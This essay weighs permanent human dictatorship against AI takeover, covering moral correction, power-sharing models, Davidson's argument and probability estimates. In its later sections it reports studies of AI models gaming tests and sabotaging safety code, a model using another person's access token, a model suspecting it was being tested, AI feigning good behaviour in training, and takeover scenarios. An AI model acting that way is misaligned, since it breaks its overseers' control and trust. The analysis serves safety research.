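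The hope of later moral correction gives the strongest reason to prefer a human ruler to an AI ruler if humans would converge with one another after reflection while AI systems would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this common view less plausible than each of two alternatives. Beings who start with different preferences might barely converge at all, or something about the world might pull humans, aliens and AI systems towards the same views. In either case, a human dictator's reflection would have little advantage over an AI ruler's.

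MacAskill and Moorhouse, however, set a very high standard by asking whether reflection would lead to a future close to the best possible one. Two people could disagree for ever about the ideal life and still agree that a regime should stop torturing prisoners. Human rulers need only enough common ground to recognise gross cruelty to make corrections of that kind, and most humans plainly have it. So MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument gives strong reason to doubt that a dictator would reach the best future, but much weaker reason to doubt that he would give up his worst practices.

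### When a ruler does not want the answer

A ruler also has to want to act on what he learns. Philosophers distinguish between wanting to do a particular thing one believes is right and wanting to do what is right, whatever it turns out to be. Someone with the first motive might devote his life to his nation's greatness and sincerely call this his duty, but would not change course if he learned that his duty lay elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people today rarely behave as if they were deeply ignorant about morality and eager to find out more.

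They give the example of buying a birthday present for one's partner. After countless years of ethical reflection, a person might conclude that his partner's interests deserve no special weight and that the money should go elsewhere. Most people would buy the present anyway and consider the self who objected an unwelcome stranger. A ruler could think the same about a wiser self who told him to dissolve his dynasty.

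He might also limit the inquiry from the start. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. A ruler could use a superintelligent adviser the same way, asking what his religion requires but never whether it is true. This is milder than banning a subject outright, but it protects the same beliefs. Even if he did hear a good argument, it might not persuade him. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. An argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may have no effect on the ruler in an afternoon, unless he has already decided to defer to his wiser self.

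### Advisers who flatter

Most people have to defend their moral views to others who can make life unpleasant for them. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, argues that moral progress often depends on open debate and on this pressure to answer opposing arguments. A dictator can escape that pressure by ending any argument he is losing. Even rulers who seek out critics may not tolerate them for long. Frederick the Great brought Voltaire to his court in 1750, but when Voltaire mocked the president of the royal academy in a pamphlet, the king had it burned in public, and his agents detained Voltaire on his way home.

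Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* predicts that a lone dictator would end up surrounded by yes-men who depend on him for everything. A small group with a single ideology could have the same problem, since its members would rarely hear from an equal who disagreed. They could also withdraw into the company of AI systems that flatter them.

AI systems already tend to flatter users. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants and found that all tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. One cause was that companies train assistants on people's ratings, and raters were more likely to prefer answers that agreed with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively agreeable, and said it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback.

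A company can reduce flattery by its AI by collecting ratings from many people, because people notice flattery of others more easily than flattery of themselves. An AI adviser that learned from one ruler's approval would have no such check. Its factual errors would sometimes come to light, for instance if it promised that a campaign would succeed and the campaign failed. Its flattery about morality would not be exposed this way, because no event forces a ruler to notice that his cruelty was unjustified.

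A ruler who understood the danger could ask an aligned system for honest advice, and it would try to give it. He would have to ask before he became used to praise, and leave the system alone after it first offended him. Perhaps one ruler in ten would do this. That is a real chance of correction, but much smaller than is implied by the claim that human rulers generally adopt better views over time.

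### Abolition and what moral progress has needed

The abolition of slavery is the usual evidence that humans correct even their worst moral errors. Whether it offers hope that a permanent regime would do the same depends on what caused it. Most agricultural societies had kept slaves for thousands of years, and a mass movement against slavery arose only in the late eighteenth century. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that abolition was far from inevitable.

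Historians disagree about how much economics explains Britain's turn against slavery. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against it as its sugar colonies became less important. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. If Drescher is right, Britain gave up a profitable system largely because many of its people had come to find it intolerable. That would support the hopeful view of human conscience, but it would also make abolition look more fragile.

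Later events also suggest that abolition could have gone differently. France's revolutionary government abolished colonial slavery in 1794, after enslaved people in what is now Haiti revolted. Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, and it lasted in the remaining French colonies until 1848. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many other countries ended slavery or slave trading because of British pressure. Brazil, for example, suppressed its slave trade in 1850, after British warships entered Brazilian ports to seize slave ships. The worldwide ban therefore resulted partly from one country's change of mind, which other countries then had to accept, so it is weaker evidence that societies reach the same conclusion independently.

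In Britain, the change of mind about the slave trade depended heavily on open argument. Campaigners formed a national society in 1787, and in 1792 Parliament received more than 500 petitions against the trade. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a draft paper in which the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that a society gains from having some members with unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be mistaken, but a few, like those of the first opponents of slavery, turn out to be advances. A regime that tolerated only the visions its ruler found reasonable would probably have silenced the early abolitionists, whom most of their contemporaries considered cranks.

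Enslaved and formerly enslaved people also fought slavery themselves. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom, published a widely read account of his life in 1789. In the winter of 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans rebelled. The authorities crushed the rebellion and executed hundreds of people, but it helped convince British politicians that slavery could not last, and Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833.

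In 1861, without much open debate, Tsar Alexander II of Russia freed more than 20 million serfs by decree, which shows that an autocrat can end an enormous wrong. But he had reasons besides conscience. Russia had recently lost the Crimean War, partly because it was economically backward, and in 1856 he told the nobles of Moscow that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. Like Chiang Ching-kuo in Taiwan, he faced pressures that a fully secure ruler would not.

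Other explanations of moral progress also give little reason to expect it to continue. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that liberal values may have spread because industrial societies with those values did better economically. If so, that cause would disappear once human labour had no economic value. They also warn that the record looks better than it is, because we judge the past by values that the same history gave us. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and it now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

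Groups such as enslaved people, women and workers won many past moral corrections partly by speaking for themselves. Factory-farmed animals cannot organise, strike or write books, and many future victims may be no better able to defend their interests. People could design digital minds that enjoyed their servitude and never complained, even if the arrangement was wrong. In both cases, the people who benefited would have to notice the wrong without being told of it, and humans have a poor record of this.

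### How many people need to share power

More powerholders should make it more likely that at least one notices what the others miss. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how many powerholders would be best. Its simplest model sorts them into three types. "Bodhisattvas", named after the compassionate figures of Buddhism, have the right values and want to fill the universe with flourishing beings. Rivals want just as much of the universe for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. Easygoers want a good life for people in our galaxy and care little about the rest of the universe.

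In the model, an auction distributes the resources of space. The easygoers bid up the price of nearby stars, while distant galaxies, which hold almost all the resources, stay cheap. Bodhisattvas and rivals divide these galaxies. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves *B*/(*R* + *B*) of the greatest possible value. If there are no bodhisattvas or rivals, it achieves roughly none of that value.

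Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, 1 in 10,000 is a rival, and powerholders are chosen at random. The probability that *N* powerholders include at least one bodhisattva or rival is 1 − 0.9998ᴺ. When they do, the bodhisattvas' share averages one half because the two types are equally common, so the expected value is half that probability.

| Powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva or rival | Expected share of the greatest possible value |
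|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 100,000 or more | nearly 100% | 50% |

This increase comes entirely from trade. If each powerholder kept an equal share of the universe, the expected share controlled by bodhisattvas would be 0.01% no matter how many people shared power. With 10,000 powerholders, a single bodhisattva can buy an enormous region from people who hardly want it. The advantage disappears if the powerholders cannot make or enforce agreements, or if one of them can conquer the others.

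The model behind the figure for a single ruler counts only what happens to distant galaxies, so an easygoing dictator who ended poverty, freed every prisoner and gave everyone on Earth an excellent life would score about zero. The figure implies that one ruler would almost certainly miss most of what the universe could offer, but it is very weak evidence about whether he would stop persecuting people. The model also assumes that a bodhisattva's values, once he has reflected, are the right ones.

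### What changes the best number

The rates of 1 in 10,000 are only an example. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 4 and 1 in a million people are bodhisattvas. It multiplies guesses about how many people are strongly committed to doing good, would reflect in the right way, and start from the right intuitions. The rarer bodhisattvas are, the more powerholders there must be before one of them is likely to be a bodhisattva.

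People who are mostly selfish could also benefit from being in a larger group, by paying together for things they all value a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* gives reducing poverty in distant countries and ending factory farming as examples. Suppose everyone values a dollar spent on ending factory farming at a thousandth of a dollar spent on their own projects. A lone ruler with these preferences would spend nothing on it. If 2,000 such people agreed to contribute a dollar each, each would get results worth two dollars to them. With 1,000 contributors they would break even, and with fewer they would refuse.

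Having more powerholders may also raise the risk that one of them destroys most of what the others value, for example by starting a wasteful race to settle space. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that a single powerholder could do this, but guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people would if they could. At a rate of 1 in a million, a group of 10,000 powerholders would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, which would barely lower the expected value. A group of a million would have about a 63% chance, which would lower the expected value in the example above from 50% to about 18%.

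The essay's overall estimate is that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1 million. This range depends heavily on guesses that nobody can check. The model also leaves out fairness, the bad character of many people who seize power, and the possibility that value stops growing in proportion to resources. For these reasons, the author suspects that the true best number is higher. The calculation also assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as two people picked at random. The members of a real junta would probably have similar backgrounds and opinions, so a hundred of them might have little more variety than ten strangers.

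The benefit to moral reflection comes with far fewer powerholders. Forethought expects an increase from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred to bring most of the gain from hearing equals who disagree. Up to about 10,000, there may be further gains from people who develop a rare moral view well enough for others to adopt it. These are also guesses, but they have more historical support than the auction does, since people have often changed their minds in argument, while selling galaxies has no precedent.

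Bargaining can fail people with the right values in other ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how someone who doesn't care about animals could extort resources from someone who does by threatening to mistreat large numbers of animals. People with good values may be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose most of what they have even if nobody carries one out. Majorities can also overrule them. Yudkowsky worries that if only 20% of people would turn out to be nice on reflection, the other 80% might vote to let anyone create and torture minds on their own computers. On that assumption, a randomly chosen dictator would have a one-in-five chance of being nice, while a majority vote might give the nice people nothing.

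People who have no share of power cannot bargain. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, a dozen European states and the United States negotiated the rules for claiming African land. Bargaining among many rulers made the agreement better for them, but no African government had a seat.

### Kinds of human rule that stay open to correction

Human regimes vary widely in how much room they leave for later moral correction. A dictator who has edited his own convictions, or has left incorruptible AI to carry out his instructions, leaves none. A dictator who can still change his mind leaves some, depending on his character and on whom he listens to. A small, like-minded group leaves slightly more. Several factions that disagree, each with independent control over some of the AI systems, leave more still, because none can simply silence the rest.

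Sharing power also works badly without open inquiry. People outside the government usually discover injustices first, and rulers who never hear about them will not debate them. Scientists have to be free to report that an animal or a digital mind can suffer, and critics to say what follows from that. But free discussion achieves little if nobody in power has to respond to it. Frederick allowed his subjects much religious debate and still decided alone when to go to war.

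A procedure for change gives people who lose an argument today a way to win it later. It has to bind the people it inconveniences. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised free speech and secret ballots but did not restrain Stalin, whose Great Terror followed shortly afterward. AI enforcement of a constitution, as MacAskill describes it, could make such promises more reliable than they have ever been, but it would also make a bad procedure as hard to escape as a good one.

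A regime with all three features would still be human rule, and might last a million years without any single group controlling its values. It resembles what Ord calls the long reflection, a period, perhaps centuries long, in which humanity has made itself safe from catastrophe and considers what future to aim for before doing anything it cannot undo. People would argue in public, try different ways of living, and postpone choices such as how to settle space or which kinds of minds to create.

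Somebody would have to prevent any group from seizing power or claiming resources during the period of moral reflection, and a dictator might offer to do so. He could invite philosophers, religious leaders and AI systems to debate freely under his protection, and he might be sincere. But he would decide who took part and when the debate ended, and nobody could make him accept its conclusions.

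## Which outcome is worse if neither can be undone

People who compare the two outcomes argue mostly about how long each would last, and much less about how bad each would be. These questions are separate, since a permanent ruler could leave everyone healthy, rich and free to speak, and the Khmer Rouge did terrible harm in only four years. If nobody could undo either regime, the chance of escape would no longer count in favour of the human one, and the comparison would depend only on what each ruler did with its power.

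A future can be bad because it lacks good things or because it contains suffering. An AI that killed everyone and filled the galaxy with paperclips would leave a future worth roughly nothing, while a ruler who kept people alive to torment them would leave one worse than nothing. Two people who agree about every fact can therefore rank the rulers differently if one mainly fears losing a good future and the other mainly fears suffering.

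### Davidson's argument

Davidson (2025), who worked on Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, argues against the usual ranking in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He calls the argument a rough note but says he is "honestly leaning towards" the view that an AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson compares the origins of each ruler's drives. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it. Society tries to punish selfishness, but nobody can read people's thoughts or watch them all the time, so people still benefit from many small selfish acts. AI developers can choose what to reward. One of their main methods is to train models on ratings from people who look for answers that seem helpful, harmless and honest. Developers can also record everything a model does and read much of its reasoning. Davidson therefore expects AI systems to live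 up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

The weak point is that raters can reward only what seems honest. Davidson accepts that as AI becomes superhuman, developers may increasingly reward it for tricking them. He hopes developers can use trusted systems to help supervise slightly more capable ones, and notes that evolution, unlike AI training, involved no attempt to reward only good behaviour.

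Davidson also thinks an AI ruler would make fewer disastrous mistakes. It would have to be extremely capable to seize power, so it should be better at handling threats and dangerous inventions. But he admits that a human ruler could take advice from equally capable AI, so this advantage depends on the human being too proud or suspicious to listen. Competence would also make a ruler with terrible goals more dangerous.

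### Conditioning on takeover

Most people would never take over the world, and one hopes most AI systems would not either, so the comparison has to be between the kind of human and the kind of AI that would. Statisticians call this conditioning, which here means assuming a takeover has happened and asking what that implies about whoever carried it out.

Davidson first pictures the possible values of humans and AI systems as two bell curves. The AI curve has a higher average because of training, but it is much wider because people know far less about what future AI systems will value. If only those with values below some threshold seize power, the AI systems that do so could be worse than the humans who do, even though the average AI is better.

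But he then argues that whether someone seizes power depends less on their ultimate goals than on whether they respect laws, property and other people's freedom. Anyone who cares only about results has a reason to take over, even if the results they want are good. An AI takeover is therefore strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI obedient, but only moderate evidence that they failed to give it good values.

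Suppose developers could produce 1,000 AI systems, of which 900 are obedient and 100 would seize power. Suppose also that 95% of the obedient systems and 60% of the others have decent values. A system picked at random then has a 91.5% chance of having decent values, while one that has taken over has a 60% chance. That 60% would be zero if training for obedience and training for decent values always failed together, and 95% if they failed independently.

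The argument therefore depends on how closely failing to make an AI obedient is linked to failing to make it care about people. Davidson gives one reason why an AI might disobey and still care about people. Some researchers think obedience is unnatural for a capable mind with goals, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can switch you off. This problem would not arise in teaching an AI to care about people. On the other hand, the same company would use similar methods for both, under the same pressure to hurry. If an AI took power by deceiving its makers, the deception would also be some evidence that it did not care about people.

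The same reasoning counts against the human. Davidson expects a person who takes over the world to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy). If one person in a hundred enjoys cruelty, and such people are twenty times as likely as others to seize absolute power, about one in six of those who seize it will enjoy cruelty. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a rare trait can be common among rulers.

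How bad a human regime would be depends on who has the opportunity to seize power, as well as on their character. Forethought thinks the people best placed to stage an AI-enabled coup are heads of AI companies, heads of state and senior officers, whom others have at least vetted in some way. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Davidson's note appeared as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, adds that if companies fail to protect their models, the ruler could be whoever manages to steal one. Such a thief would probably be a worse ruler than the company's managers, so security affects how bad a human takeover would be as well as how likely it is.

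### Whether AI systems are kind

Davidson's case relies on AI systems having been trained mostly to be pleasant to interact with, and he doubts this will last. Developers are running out of human writing to train on, so he expects them to rely more on tasks that software can score, such as games, programming and AI research. These scores reward steady progress, efficient use of resources and doing nothing unnecessary. An AI with mainly these drives might use the future for something nearly worthless to people. Davidson still expects AI to get some training in kindness, so he thinks an AI ruler would waste much of the future but also create a lot that people would value.

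He thinks the balance will vary by industry, with AI for counselling or teaching getting far more training in kindness than AI for logistics. Developers could also shift the balance deliberately, for example by training a programming system in a simulated company with colleagues and customers and sometimes judging how it treated them.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied on LessWrong that Davidson is right if alignment is easy. Hubinger expected it to be easy if developers only trained models to imitate human text and added a little training on human ratings. But he expected them to do much more training on outcomes, which rewards a model for getting the right result, and he thought this would make alignment harder.

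Experiments since then support his worry. In late 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tests where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of trials. Ordinary training on conversations made it behave well in chat but not in longer tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, so developers may be able to limit the problem once they notice it.

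Jan Betley and colleagues found a similar effect with a much smaller change, in a paper *Nature* published in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of writing insecure code without warning the user. On a set of unrelated questions, it then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code to teach a class. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of character it was, which suggests that an AI's kindness can be less firmly fixed than a person's.

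Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on how the model behaved in tests, describes a low overall rate of misaligned behaviour, but also cases in which the model went beyond its instructions. In one, it lacked the login it needed for a task, so it found and used an access token that it knew belonged to somebody else. It was also more willing than earlier models to deceive other participants in a simulation when instructed to pursue one narrow goal.

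These cases fit Davidson's distinction between obedience and values fairly well. A model that uses a login without permission to finish its user's work is disobedient but not cruel. But the cases also fit his worry that training on tasks produces systems that care more about completing the tasks than about the people affected.

Comparisons of AI models' altruism with people's give mixed results. In one experiment with older models, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of AI agents play a game in which each agent could give up resources to benefit another. Over several generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became generous, while those running on GPT-4o mostly stopped giving. After reviewing several such experiments, one LessWrong commenter guessed that Claude was probably more altruistic than the median Western human and that most other models were about the same or slightly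 worse. The models had nothing to gain or lose, so generosity may have been easier for them than it is for people.

None of these tests can show how a model would behave with absolute power. Another commenter on Davidson's note argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, because that is how it would eventually get the chance to pursue them. Its good behaviour would then be no evidence of good values. Others replied that a model that never stops playing a character is that character. Their reply is persuasive for ordinary situations, which testers can reproduce, but nobody can put a model in real control of the world to see what it does. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, also sometimes wrote during tests that it suspected it was being tested.

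### Why many still prefer the human

Davidson claims in his title only that human takeover *might* be worse than AI takeover. After reading his note, one commenter thought, with significant uncertainty, that human takeover would be better in expectation, meaning on average across all the ways each takeover could go, weighted by how likely each is. He recalled that researchers who had discussed the question before had reached the same view.

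The main reason people give for thinking misaligned AI would be worse is extinction. Almost no competent human wants everyone dead, whereas many possible AI goals would lead to extinction, including goals that have nothing to do with people. One commenter doubted that history offers much reassurance, since every past conqueror needed other people. If Hitler could have replaced anyone on Earth with beings he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. Another commenter answered that survivors leave a chance of something better, while extinction leaves none. That is a good reply if human rule can change. If it can't, survival matters only for the lives the survivors would have, which might be good or terrible.

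A dictator might also want love, admiration or fear from other people, which would give him a reason to keep them alive. The commenter who made this point thought AI companions would not satisfy most people, while his opponent expected them to be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than human ones. Even if rulers do prefer human company, wanting to be feared would not give them a reason to treat people well.

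A different argument for preferring the human ruler is that cruel people usually have strong wishes about the people around them but few about other galaxies. A dictator's palace might therefore be a terrible place while most of the universe was fairly good. Another reader objected that many people have strong and ugly views about how everyone should live, and that a ruler who wanted to survive as long as possible would take distant resources for himself. The argument holds only if the ruler is indifferent to most of the universe and willing to let others use it.

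Some of the disagreement is about which worlds to compare. A person deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where alignment only just succeeds with worlds where it only just fails. An AI that came close to being aligned would probably keep some human values, which makes its rule look better. A person who already thinks alignment is very hard expects the AI to have alien goals, so a takeover would not change their view of its values. Hubinger and Davidson disagree partly because each is imagining a different kind of AI.

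### Deliberate cruelty

A misaligned AI might kill people because they were in its way, but it would need a special reason to torment them, since causing suffering does not help with most goals. Humans have many reasons to cause suffering. One commenter lists revenge, envy, sadism, religious dogma, notions of justice and the wish to keep others in their place, among others. Davidson agrees that humans are more likely to be cruel on purpose, and considers this one way human takeover could be especially bad.

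Power may also attract cruel people. In a 2020 essay, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had unusually strong malevolent traits, including sadism, and that people with such traits are more likely to seek and win power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* makes a similar point about those willing to seize power, and adds that even well-meaning rulers would be tempted to abandon other people's interests once nobody could punish them.

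A fully secure ruler would have less need to torture dissidents, since they could not threaten him. 80,000 Hours mentions this and the possibility of someone reluctantly taking power to stop others from building unsafe AI, but finds neither very convincing. A secure ruler could still be cruel out of spite or fanaticism, and with loyal AI he would not need guards or clerks willing to take part.

AI cruelty is less familiar but possible. An AI that bargained with rivals might threaten to hurt people those rivals cared about, and might carry out a threat to protect its reputation. An almost aligned AI could also be worse than one with no interest in people, which would have no reason to keep them in bad conditions for ever. The almost aligned AI might want people alive but misunderstand what is good for them. A model trained on human writing might also learn vengefulness from it, as the hostile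 answers in Betley's experiment suggest.

The evidence suggests that humans are more likely than AI to rule with deliberate cruelty, because history contains many cruel human rulers. But no AI has ever ruled, so nobody knows how cruel one might be. People who think extreme suffering matters far more than lost happiness should give the risk of human cruelty great weight, and some of them would prefer extinction to the worst human regimes.

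### A worked comparison

On a scale where the best possible future has a value of 1 and an empty universe 0, futures worse than an empty universe have negative values. A regime's expected value is the chance that someone eventually corrects it times the value of the corrected future, plus the chance that nobody does times the value of the uncorrected regime.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a corrected future is worth 0.5, and the chance of correction is 20% after human rule and 2% after AI rule. Suppose also that without correction, AI rule is worth 0.05, because the AI keeps some human values, and human rule is worth 0.02.

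- Human rule scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.116.
- AI rule scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.059.

Human rule scores higher than AI rule, although the uncorrected human regime is the worse of the two. If uncorrected human rule is instead worth −0.1, because some rulers are cruel, human rule scores only 0.02, which is lower than AI rule. The table varies one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Human rule | AI rule |
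|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.116 | 0.059 |
| Uncorrected human rule worth −0.1 | 0.020 | 0.059 |
| Human rule as hard to correct as AI rule (2%) | 0.030 | 0.059 |
| No correction possible under either ruler | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Uncorrected AI rule worth 0 | 0.116 | 0.010 |
| Uncorrected human rule worth −0.1 and uncorrected AI rule worth 0 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

With the starting values, almost all of human rule's score comes from the chance of correction. Human rule stays ahead as long as that chance is above about 8%, or about 27% if uncorrected human rule is worth −0.1. The first row is therefore unreliable for anyone who believes that AI enforcement and ageless rulers could make a human regime nearly as hard to change as an AI's.

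Cruelty can have a large effect even when it is unlikely. Suppose that most uncorrected human regimes are worth 0.02 but a few are worth −1, as bad as the best future is good. Human rule becomes worse than AI rule once about 7% of the uncorrected regimes are that bad. The share of cruel rulers could be much higher than 7% with human rule still ahead, because few rulers who enjoy cruelty would want to fill the universe with it.

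The value given to uncorrected AI rule matters just as much. The last row shows that human rule can come out slightly ahead even under the harsher view of human rulers, if an AI's future is worth nothing. Someone convinced that value is fragile would choose a number close to zero, while Davidson would choose a higher one. If neither regime can change, the disagreement is entirely about these numbers, and past regimes provide little evidence about them because none had this much power.

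### How likely each outcome is

How much to worry about either outcome depends partly on how likely it is, though which is worse does not. In his 80,000 Hours profile of stable totalitarianism, Stephen Clare sets out three conditions for it. A totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate at least a substantial part of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. Many regimes have met the first condition, but none has met the third. The largest empires came some way towards the second, with Britain ruling about a quarter of the world's people and the Mongols about 30%.

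The profile's estimate uses different steps. It gives a 25% chance that technology will make entrenchment possible over roughly the next century, a 25% chance that someone will then try it, and a 5% chance that they will succeed, which multiply to about 0.3%. The 5% figure lowers the total most, and it is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. Raising it to 50% would raise the total to about 3%.

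Caplan puts the chance of a totalitarian world government that lasts at least a thousand years at 5%, and he attributes most of the danger to political unification. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease in the next thousand years, and rises to 25% if only one country remains.

Other estimates concern coups, which are much easier than permanent rule. The description of *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Davidson, puts the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years at 10%. Such a coup could happen in one country and fail within a year. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he notes that military coups are very rare in mature democracies, but that elected leaders have removed the checks on their power in Venezuela and, to a lesser extent, Hungary. He expects AI to make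 it easier for elected leaders to do this.

Published estimates for AI takeover are mostly much higher. Ord put the existential risk from unaligned AI at one in ten over the next century. In an older 80,000 Hours interview, *How quickly AI could transform the world*, Davidson said his estimate for AI taking over by 2070 had risen from a bit above 10% to nearly 20%. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting of AI safety leaders gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. That question does not separate rule by AI from rule by a few humans, and a commenter pointed out that the attendees were heavily selected for sharing similar views.

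The gap between 0.3% and 10% or more exists partly because people were estimating different things. Clare's figure covers only regimes that dominate and entrench themselves, while an AI takeover might count even if the AI later lost control. Still, most people who have given numbers consider AI takeover more likely. Davidson leans towards thinking human takeover is worse, but he told AXRP that AI-enabled coups were probably second to AI takeover in importance. He thinks work on coups is more valuable at the margin because far fewer people do it.

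### Whether one takeover would prevent the other

The two risks are linked, since a human who ruled the world could stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. In a LessWrong post announcing its work on coups, Forethought said the work would be worthwhile even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. A reader replied that, in that case, human takeover might be the best thing that could happen. If an AI takeover would destroy all the future's value and a human one a tenth of it, a certain human takeover would lose 10% of that value. Leaving things alone would lose more on average if the chance of AI takeover is above 10%.

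This reasoning contains another conditioning error. If AI systems seize a country for a human and then hand him the power, alignment has probably gone fairly well. The risk of AI takeover in that world might have been 5% rather than 25%, in which case the coup would have done more harm than it prevented. Human takeovers would therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody took over.

A human regime might also only appear to be in control. Misaligned AI systems could find a human leader useful for a while, for instance in dealing with foreign governments, and let him believe he was in charge until they no longer needed him. People outside his government would have no way of telling whether he or the AI systems ruled them.
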